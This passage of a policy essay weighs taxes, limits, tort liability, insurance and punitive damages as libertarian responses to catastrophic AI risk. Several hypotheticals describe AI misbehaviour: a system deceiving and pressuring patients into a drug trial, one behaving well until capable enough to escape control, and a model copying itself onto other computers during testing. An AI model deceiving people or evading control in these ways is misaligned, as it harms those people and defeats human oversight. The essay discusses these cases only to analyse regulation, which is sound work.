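The usual figure also measures what people want for risking their own lives while everyone else survives. In an extinction, a mother would lose her children too, and she might want far more than $10,000 for a 0.1% chance of that. But some people would want less, and a man with an incurable disease might even pay the developer to work faster if he thought AI would find a cure.

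### Whose estimate?

The bill is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on the extreme risks of AI in which the 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th. If those estimates were 1% and 0.01%, the developer would owe Americans either $34 trillion or $340 billion. Nobody could pay the larger bill, and our rich company could only just pay the smaller one.

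Soares suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, might supply the probability. But a trader who bets correctly on extinction can't collect the winnings, which is the same defect Soares found in ordinary insurance. Markets might work better for smaller disasters that traders would survive.

Another reader estimated the premium from a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100. The reader valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, assigned no value to human lives, and spread the expected loss over 77 years. The premium came to about $100 billion a year.

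The same reader found a loophole in Soares's proposal to let companies pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI might create. A company that planned to keep 10% of that wealth and give humanity the rest could settle its bill by promising to keep only 9%, then carry on as before. The charge may not deter anyone if such promises count as payment, but requiring cash could stop a project that most people would have gladly accepted for its benefits.

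### People who would refuse, and people not yet born

Soares describes the payment as a trade, which either side can normally refuse. Some people would refuse no matter how much they were offered. To prevent one refusal from stopping the developer, officials must set a price that everyone has to accept, and the scheme becomes a compulsory purchase of part of each person's safety.

Full compensation in Nozick's sense is impossible for a person who would not accept a risk for any amount of money. Nozick's followers therefore seem to be left with prohibiting large risks, though billing whoever imposes the risk, as in the airline example, remains reasonable for small ones.

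People not yet born cannot consent to a risk or collect compensation for it. A developer could put money in a trust for later generations, but the trust would pay out only if humanity survived, and those never born because of extinction would get nothing. Soares leaves open whether they count. But he says that premiums should ideally reflect everything humanity could go on to achieve in the universe, which would make almost any noticeable risk unaffordable. A libertarian who thinks that only existing people have rights would set much lower premiums.

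The people at risk may also receive none of the money from a tax. Faivre and Cen point out that the revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for a purpose, as California did with part of a tobacco tax to fund prevention lessons in schools. The state could instead divide the revenue equally among its residents, which would make the tax similar to Soares's proposal, though people in other countries would still get nothing. A government that came to depend on the revenue would also have a reason to let the risk continue.

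### Taxes and limits in economic models

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) compares taxes with direct limits on the use of AI. It models an economy where every industry can switch to a powerful new technology that may prove disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the safer it appears, so society gains by adopting it gradually. Companies adopt it too fast because they ignore some of the damage to others.

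Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the tax that corrects this by multiplying three numbers: the chance of a disaster in the coming year, the chance that the industry will be unable to stop using the technology, and the present value of the damage it would then do to others. In their numerical example, the first is initially about 1% and the second is 50%. If the industry would do $14 billion of damage a year to others, growing by 2.6% a year as the technology improves, the present value of that damage at their 4% discount rate is $1 trillion. The tax is therefore 1% × 50% × $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year.

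In the same example, the best policy takes about 40 years to spread the technology to every industry. If the technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year, the best policy takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

A separate tax for each industry can produce the best outcome in this model, but officials would need to know a great deal about every industry. A single rate often fails because it can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, while a hospital would suffer from its own AI's mistakes. A uniform tax would delay both, but the social media company would still adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the state can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen,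 and does better still by combining this with a tax.

This ban is fairly liberal because it is temporary and allows most uses. But the model is about using AI, not training it, and assumes that the chance of disaster is the same however many industries adopt it. It is therefore of little use for assessing a system that might escape from the laboratory before it is sold.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what happens when developers are more optimistic than regulators. In the paper, a developer can release a model to everyone, or try it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release it. If the developer and regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm, charged after the harm occurs, leads to the best outcome. If they disagree, the tax no longer does. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance of Ball's $5 trillion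 attack is 1% and the developer thinks it is 0.01%. Even a developer rich enough to pay in full would expect to owe only $500 million, while the regulator would expect $50 billion in harm. The developer would release the model for a profit of $10 billion.

The regulator could instead use its own estimate and collect the tax before release. But an optimistic developer would still underrate the harm to itself and misjudge how widely to test, so the ideal tax depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe this belief, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

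Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a compulsory test on a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves the AI system or has it withdrawn. The limit applies to every developer who would like to reach more users, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. In their model, this produces the best outcome even when developers can't pay for all the harm they do.

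The result depends heavily on its assumptions. In an early version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that official approval was not enough and preferred compulsory testing combined with liability. That version assumed that developers and regulators agreed about the risk, and it also let developers choose how novel a model to build. The 2026 version judges outcomes by society's beliefs and assumes the regulator shares them, so if the regulator is wrong, the policy enforces the mistake. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. That suits disinformation, but a model that could copy itself onto other computers might do all its damage during the test.

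Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn about the danger, or whether it can learn anything. They find that the policy with the least bad worst case is a fixed fee and a hard limit that the regulator can move as it learns more, with no tax on each additional step of research. Below the limit, the developer can respond to bad news. Since it always wants to go further than the regulator does, the regulator would agree with any decision to stop. If the regulator only taxed each step, a developer that saw no accidents might grow slightly more confident each month and continue well past the point where the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence.

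Planning for the worst case makes sense when the harm would be irreversible, though it could be expensive if the technology proves safe. The economist Joshua Gans is more favourable to acting after the event, and finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many situations, though extinction can't be one of them.

### When a limit works better than a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman gave the classic answer to whether a regulator should set a price or a limit. The regulator does not know how many units companies will choose at a given price, or what a given limit will cost them. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his result, limits are preferable when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large and harmful change in the quantity.

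Suppose ten large training runs a year are safe but an eleventh would probably cause a disaster. Regulators tax each run $1 billion because they think only ten runs are worth that much. But another twenty are worth $1.1 billion each, so companies carry out thirty. By misjudging the value of a run by only $100 million, the regulators have probably allowed a disaster that a limit of ten runs would have prevented.

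Now suppose every run does $1 billion of expected harm, however many there are. The charge works well even if regulators can't predict how many runs there will be, because companies go ahead only with runs worth more than the harm they do. A limit of ten would stop twenty worthwhile runs. A tax therefore suits harms that build up steadily, such as ordinary online fraud, while a limit suits dangers that rise sharply past some point.

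The state could combine the two by auctioning ten permits. Officials would set the number of runs, and the highest bidders would carry them out. But if a single run could kill everyone, the permits might go to the wrong companies. The highest bidders would be those that expected the most profit, and they could easily be the developers least worried about the danger.

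## Tort liability and compulsory insurance

To set a tax or grant a permit, officials must estimate how dangerous an AI model is before it has hurt anyone, whereas a court can wait until someone has been harmed. Under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, an injured person sues whoever injured him, and a defendant who loses pays for the damage. Many classical liberals prefer this to regulation because a developer pays only after harm has happened and, until then, decides for itself how to prevent it.

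### What courts do well

An AI company might make its model harder to use for hacking by monitoring its customers, retraining the model or waiting six months for better safeguards. A regulator would have to pick one of these for the whole industry, usually knowing less about each model than the engineers who built it. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to choose whatever works best for its own model, including a method the regulator doesn't know about. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a large advantage of liability for governing AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so nobody could write the rules.

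He prefers lawsuits to a tax on AI because victims can often identify the system that hurt them, while nobody can count units of danger to tax. He favours taxes on carbon because officials can count tons of carbon dioxide and every ton does about the same damage, whereas nobody can trace a flood to a particular car.

Relying on courts also requires less trust in government. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an industry trying to escape liability has to influence many courts in many states, which is harder than influencing one agency. Tort liability also avoids punishing developers for harm they are only predicted to cause, because a developer whose model hurts nobody owes nothing.

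### What a victim has to prove

The victim usually has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil compares this with a car accident. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether he needed such a heavy car. The victim of an AI system likewise has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, not building the system doesn't count as one. If a company runs all the usual tests and a criminal still gets round the safeguards, the company will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail.

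The victim must also prove that the company's conduct caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Even a victim who can prove their case may collect little if the company can't pay the damages, as in Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

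### Shavell's conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four factors for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when the people who run a risky activity know more about it than a regulator would. It is also usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for all the harm, or when they might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm takes years to appear.

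Liability is clearly better than regulation when an AI agent deletes a customer's files, because the customer knows what happened and the company can pay. The case for regulation is strong for a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay for the damage and might escape a lawsuit. Relying on liability would also save little in administrative costs, since only a few companies build frontier models. The developer probably still knows more about its model than officials do, which is a reason to let it choose many of its own precautions, but not to rely on lawsuits to make it take them.

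### Shareholders and strangers

Company law makes the problem of payment worse, because shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment but not their houses or other savings. Nozick remarked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that companies in a minimal state would have unlimited liability to outsiders. A bank that lends to a company can agree to seek repayment only from the company's assets, and can charge more interest in return. A patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has made no such agreement, so no contract limits what he may claim.

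Removing shareholders' limited liability would let a libertarian increase what victims can collect without creating a regulator. Suppose the shareholders of Ball's $800 billion company had another $2 trillion between them. If they were personally liable, victims of the $5 trillion attack could in theory recover up to $2.8 trillion, leaving at least $2.2 trillion unpaid. Investors would also have a reason to ask what a company was training before they bought its shares. In practice, courts would have to pursue millions of savers in many countries, and rich investors might sell their shares to people with little to lose.

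### Weil's scheme

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes changes to American law aimed at keeping the advantages of liability while dealing with developers who can't pay. Weil was still presenting the main changes two years later, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Weil would make developers strictly liable by treating the training and release of advanced, unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Victims would still have to show that the system injured them. He thinks strict liability would also encourage companies to invent new safety methods, since a company can usually avoid a finding of negligence just by adopting the established ones.

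Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set the amount based on an estimate of the worst harm a model could do. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer willing to sell a policy it could afford, or investors willing to put up enough capital, so an optimistic founder would have to convince someone more cautious. Murphy expected insurers to play a similar role in a society without a state, but Weil's version gives some discretion to officials, who could block a model by demanding impossibly high cover.

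In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP recorded in 2024, Weil said that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. For harms too large to insure, he would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Since nobody can collect after a catastrophe, he would make the developer pay for the risk of one after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

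In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest methods fail, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

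Weil would send part of such awards to an AI safety fund. He would also have courts take a broad view of which harms a developer could foresee. In cases of death, he would have damages include the value of the victim's life to the victim, which American tort law largely ignores.

The punitive damages are the hardest part for a strict libertarian to accept. The patients receive 200 times their own loss because of a danger that mostly threatened other people, who receive nothing. Nozick thought it fairest to compensate everyone exposed to the risk. Rothbard, who demanded proof of actual harm, could hardly accept damages for a catastrophe that never happened. A classical liberal who cares mainly about incentives need not object to who receives the money.

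American judges would probably object as well. They allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far such damages may exceed the victim's loss. Weil thinks courts could change much of this themselves but doesn't expect them to, so he looks to legislatures.

### Checking the arithmetic

Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller, related accident that does one victim $20 million of harm. To make the developer bear the catastrophic risk, a court must award $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

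Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's loss, and *CT* is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to compensate. *EP* measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *EA* is the average of that measure over all the smaller accidents.

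In the example, *N* is $100 million, *CP* is $20 million, and *CT* is 1% of *CP*, or $200,000. There is only one kind of smaller accident, so *EP* equals *EA*. The award is therefore $100 million × 100 × 1, or $10 billion, as it should be.

However, Weil also writes that estimating *CT* only requires working out how much compensable harm the system "has actually done". If *CT* is the $20 million of harm actually done, the award falls to $100 million. The developer had a 1% chance of paying it, so its expected payment was $1 million, a hundredth of the risk it created. Weil's clinical-trial example has the same defect. An award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the full $2 billion risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. For the scheme to work as he intends, juries must use the expected harm, which means estimating the probabilities of both the smaller accident and the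 catastrophe.

Even then, the scheme can only cover catastrophes up to a certain size. In his Noema essay, Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. The example has that ratio, so with $10 billion of insurance the scheme can cover a loss of up to $10 trillion.

At $10 million a life, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would be an expected loss of $80 billion. If the related accident had a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion to cover that expected loss, which is ten times what Ball's hypothetical company is worth.

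### Preventing the wrong accidents

A developer could also escape punitive damages by preventing the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. After the drug trial, for example, it might train its system never to lie to patients but not change whatever made the system willing to deceive people. Weil called this a potential "Goodhart problem" in the discussion of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

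He replies that courts should award heavy punitive damages only when preventing the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Suppose two kinds of accident each have a 1% chance of doing $20 million of harm. Precautions that halve the risk of the first also halve the risk of catastrophe, so *EP* is 1. Precautions that halve the risk of the second reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, so *EP* is 0.2. The average is 0.6, and the formula gives about $8.3 billion for the first accident and $1.7 billion for the second. The developer therefore has more reason to prevent the accident whose precautions do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

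The formula also removes some of the benefit of making smaller accidents rarer. In the original example, if the developer cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.5% but does not reduce the risk of the catastrophe, *CT* halves and the award doubles to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million.

This reply fails when the smaller accident becomes very rare. At a chance of 0.01%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, more than Ball's company could pay. If the developer prevents the accident completely, nobody sues. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few smaller accidents as warnings, and says society might then need to require official approval for AI systems, as it does for medicines. The scheme is therefore least useful against an AI system that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape human control.

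Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability may stop companies from investigating and disclosing risks, since a plaintiff could later use a worrying test result against them. This especially troubles him because society relies on developers to discover those risks, and he concludes that government or independent experts must check their work.

On the other hand, a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to look for evidence of it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. Strict liability would make such evidence less important, so companies would have less to fear from keeping records. But they would still have some reason to fear it under the punitive damages Weil proposes, because juries would estimate the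 catastrophic risk from what the developer knew or should have known.

### Judges and juries

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to letting courts decide what counts as safe AI, because the first substantial safety standards would then come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic". A jury might have to decide whether a company should have designed its training algorithm differently, and the peculiar facts of that one case could then shape the whole industry.

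Ball's main illustration in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* is the weedkiller Roundup. A California groundskeeper who had been soaked in it developed cancer and sued the manufacturer. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the chemical was unlikely to cause cancer, but the jury awarded him $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals. Ball adds that victims receive about half the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

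Ball also thinks it makes little sense to sue developers over misuse of a technology as general as AI, since nobody sues the electricity company when a fraudster uses its power. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers did, he would soon stop selling the water. But Ball accepts that a company should probably be liable if its model escaped during testing and began defrauding people. His objection to liability is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, a distinction that Nozick's principle also supports.

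Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty earlier. A jury meets after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and each side can bring experts to explain why. A regulator has to estimate the danger beforehand and know which precautions would reduce it. Weil thinks juries can make mistakes without undermining the incentive, provided they don't consistently award too much or too little. That is reasonable when there are many small cases, but less reassuring when one verdict could cost $10 billion.

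Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a useful but secondary role, filling gaps until there are adequate regulations and supporting those regulations afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Besides the problem of payment, they worry about a "winner's curse", in which the companies most willing to release dangerous models are those that underestimate the danger most. Weil relies on insurers to restrain such companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that compulsory insurance could remedy some of liability's shortcomings, but they leave the question to further research. They note that insurers usually cap payouts and may be poor at monitoring their customers.

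They disagree about strict liability too. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion and give the public another $10 billion of benefits, but would also do $2 billion of harm even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though the total benefits exceed the harm by $9 billion. Under negligence law, a developer that took those precautions would release the model and leave the victims uncompensated.

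Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely for this reason. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the public benefits separately with grants, tax credits or prizes. A classical liberal may dislike subsidizing AI companies, but the alternative is to make victims bear losses for other people's benefit.

### Caps, pools and shields

The United States changed liability law for nuclear power in 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act limits what nuclear power companies must pay after an accident and requires them to buy insurance up to that limit. The public in effect bears the risk of damage above it. Ball suggests in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that a similar system of collective insurance might eventually suit catastrophic AI risk.

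Weil thinks a liability cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes the incentive where the damage is greatest. He adds that regulators can require nuclear power stations to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the most capable AI. Libertarians can also object that the cap is a subsidy provided partly by people near the power station, who have not agreed to bear the uninsured risk.

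A pool could spread the cost across the industry instead. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes "shared residual liability", under which AI companies would bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes. If Ball's company went bankrupt after the $5 trillion attack, nine rivals of the same size could cover the remaining $4.2 trillion by paying about $470 billion each. Every company would then have a reason to share its safety methods with the others. But a careful company could lose more than half its value because of a rival's recklessness, which is hard to justify if people should pay only for their own wrongs. The arrangement would be less objectionable if companies joined voluntarily.

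Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. Under Ball's plan, government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards and inspect developers who chose to join. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body became too lenient, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that such conditional immunity would give companies less reason to do more than the standards require.

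A liability shield takes a legal claim away from someone who never agreed to give it up, even though it may look like deregulation. One reader who replied to Ball pointed out that contracts between developers and their customers cannot settle what a developer owes a bystander. The law has to leave the loss with one of them, and the reader thought a careless developer should bear it. A follower of Nozick has even more reason to agree, since protecting people from uncompensated injury is one of the few things Nozick allows the state to do.

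### Bills and exclusions

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. The same year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. According to Ramakrishnan, legislators have mostly focused on harms like those in the first lawsuits, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots, rather than on catastrophes.

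The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 because member states could not agree, according to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove causation and let courts order companies to disclose data about their systems. These measures would have helped victims sue, but would not have ensured that companies could pay the damages.

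Insurers are also becoming more cautious. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insurance and hurt the people it should protect.

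If no insurer will cover a frontier model and investors will not provide the capital, Weil's insurance requirement keeps the model off the market, as a ban would. A classical liberal might still prefer the requirement, because a developer could release the model by persuading one insurer that it was safe enough, without waiting for officials to change the law.

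## The dispute among free-market thinkers over whether the danger is real

Free-market writers who share nearly all their principles often disagree about whether the danger is real. Some think an AI catastrophe is so unlikely that rules against it would do more harm than good, while others think some kinds of catastrophe are already possible. An insurer that refuses to cover a frontier model has also made a judgement about the facts, as has a legislator who requires the insurance.

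### A danger too remote to regulate

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that governments should not yet regulate AI to prevent human extinction. He thought the danger was neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators would hold back useful work because they couldn't tell which lines of research were leading towards it. He also argued that if a democracy restrained its researchers, a rogue nation might overtake it, and that a treaty wouldn't help because no country could verify that another had stopped. He preferred government subsidies for AI that posed no existential threat, because this work would build up knowledge of the dangers.

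Only part of this argument depends on the danger being remote. A regulator who knew that the chance of extinction was 10% might still not know which experiment to stop. But McGinnis's remedy has a similar weakness, because officials who can't recognise dangerous research would also struggle to recognise the safe research they were meant to subsidise.

In *Rules for Robots*, published in 2023 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, the economist James Broughel argued that anyone proposing an AI rule should follow the steps that American agencies are already supposed to follow: show that a problem exists, define the result they want, list several ways to get it and then rank them. He put the burden of proof on those who want to regulate in advance, and thought that most of them had not completed the first step. For example, an open letter in 2023 called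 for a six-month pause in AI research. Broughel objected that there was little evidence for its assumption that models became more dangerous as developers used more computing power.

### Kyoto and golden rice

Broughel compared the AI debate to the climate debate of the 1990s, when the United States was deciding whether to join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Fred Smith, who founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), had asked whether global warming was happening, how much harm it would do, and whether any policy could prevent that harm at a reasonable cost. Broughel asked the same three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. He pointed out that the United States never joined the treaty but still roughly met the target it would have had.

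The comparison also supports the other side. Broughel acknowledged that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, though this was less clear in the 1990s. People who worried about the danger before it was proven turned out to be right about it, even if Smith was right to doubt the treaty.

Broughel also asked whether a society should try to prevent a disaster or become rich and adaptable enough to cope with one, a strategy he called *resilience*. He compared the two strategies in eight scenarios, which differed in how bad AGI would be and whether policy could do anything about it. He found resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But counting scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is. Resilience easily wins if AGI is harmless or no policy would work, but those cases don't help us decide what to do if AGI is dangerous and a policy might help. Resilience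 also can't work if the disaster kills everyone.

Broughel's most persuasive point was that caution can kill people too. Scientists developed golden rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and by some estimates European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years. A rule that delays AI-designed medicines might do similar harm. He added that a pause could make an AI catastrophe more likely if careful companies obeyed it and terrorists or hostile states did not.

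He still thought strict oversight could make sense when a harm was fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he considered it reasonable for the law to restrict access to AI software that would probably give people an easy way to make dangerous pathogens. He wrote this three years before most of the current argument about catastrophic misuse, and it means that evidence could change his position.

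### Tiny chances of vast harm

Under Feinberg's rule, the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may act. This creates a problem when the harm is extinction, because even a minuscule probability could seem to justify intervention. Broughel called this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a philosophers' story about an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an immense reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. If the promised reward is big enough, handing over the wallet seems a good bet even when there is only a minuscule chance that the mugger is honest.

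Suppose somebody says that a new chess program has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 million. Under a simple cost-benefit test, the state could spend almost that much to stop the program. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be only $80,000, but nobody could produce evidence to show which estimate was right. The program might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of inspiring a discovery that saves humanity, in which case banning it would also carry an expected loss of $80 million.

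A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which makes it harder to dismiss. How much weight to give it depends partly on where the number came from. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits, but someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance for an AI model may only mean that the danger seems small.

A rule that excludes any risk below one in a million would have to apply to the whole programme of AI development rather than to each training run. If developers carried out 1,000 runs, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of disaster, a run-by-run rule would exclude every one of them, although the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000. But a rule applied to the whole programme would not exclude very much.

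Broughel proposed relying less on multiplying the probability by the loss. He would ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. Where people agree that they must avoid an outcome, he would compare the costs of different ways to avoid it. For example, if a testing rule and a ban would each halve the risk, officials could choose the cheaper one without assigning a monetary value to human survival.

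This works well for the chess program but less well for a disaster that can happen only once, because the conclusive evidence would come too late. Broughel admitted that waiting to see might not work for existential risks, but he presumed that there would be "early signs of problems before an AI apocalypse". That is a reasonable hope, but early signs help only if people are willing to recognise them.

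The charge of Pascal's mugging also fails against anyone who thinks the probability is high. Jones's main example assumed a 1% chance of extinction, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Engineers would close a bridge they thought had a 1% chance of collapsing this year, and nobody would call that Pascal's mugging. The people most worried about AI give figures well above 1%. They may be badly wrong about AI, but that would not be a mistake about how to treat small probabilities.

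### Panic as an explanation

Free-market writers who consider the danger remote need to explain why so many people fear it. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) blame a *technopanic*, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Barkley worked at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and Thierer is an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

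They trace the panic through the news. In 2022, a Google engineer said one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The next year, a *New York Times* columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, and soon *Time* had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Each outlet had a reason to make a more alarming claim than the last. They also list signs of panic in writing, including religious language about end times, allusions to *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping government control that ignore its downsides. One of their examples is an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

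Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue sensibly. Their evidence helps explain why newspapers covered extinction more than other risks, but it does not show how large the risk of extinction is, because people can exaggerate a real danger. Calls for sweeping control are also weak evidence of panic, since a sufficiently dangerous technology would justify some of them. Yudkowsky's proposal is extreme, but we can't tell from that whether he is right about AI.

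Other writers combine the claim that fear of AI is a panic with Hayek's view that planners know too little. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* calls this fear a moral panic like those that greet every new technology. It accuses would-be regulators of what Hayek called the "fatal conceit", because they want to design the outcome of a technology that has hardly developed. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Unlike Hayek's argument, which is about the limits of what officials know, this description is a claim about machines that evidence about them could disprove.

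The panic theory explains the press's behavior better than the companies'. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) points out that the leaders of the major frontier developers have themselves warned of catastrophic risk and asked for regulation. She notes that industries do not usually do this, and concludes that the debate over whether government needs to act should be over. That goes too far, because an executive could want regulation for selfish reasons. Broughel warned in 2023 that licensing might protect large companies from open-source rivals. He also opposed a commission on AI, which he thought would look for ways to justify its own existence. The executives know their systems well, so their warnings are still some evidence of danger, but Congress would be wise to examine the systems too.

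Thierer's general rule is that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", in the words of R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. Specific laws can deal with specific abuses. The rule is much clearer than a general plea for innovation, and it allows for exceptions, but governments that follow it may respond too late to a danger that grows quickly. *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's study of how governments might regulate AI, gives two examples of experts who misjudged fast growth. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less common than flu. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would slow, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that makes it about nine times as large in ten years.

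### Ball's four reasons

Dean Ball agrees with Thierer about most AI laws. He opposes rules on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and most business uses of AI, and he would repeal many older regulations that have nothing to do with AI. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, when he proposed private certification for AI developers in 2025. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026, he gives four reasons for making an exception of catastrophic misuse:

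1. Catastrophes are very bad, and the world would be better with less large-scale death and destruction.
2. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state at all.
3. Companies have too little incentive to prevent losses greater than they could ever pay for.
4. The state will get involved anyway once AI models can serve as weapons, so people who distrust it should help define its role early.

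The first three reasons depend on the danger being real. The fourth requires only that officials believe it is, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could accept it. Ball says this practical reason may be the most important. He thinks libertarians who share his fear of state control have "mostly defaulted to denying that the catastrophic risks exist". He considers denial a bad strategy that at best delays the government a little. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, another essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls ignoring these risks both a substantive and a political mistake, because it puts opponents of regulation in the untenable position of treating every AI law as equally bad.

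Ball's accusation is only partly fair. Broughel conceded that AI might be dangerous, as did Thierer and his co-authors in their paper on technopanic. But a concession that never affects a writer's conclusions can look a lot like denial, and Ball was also complaining about people who merely played down the risks.

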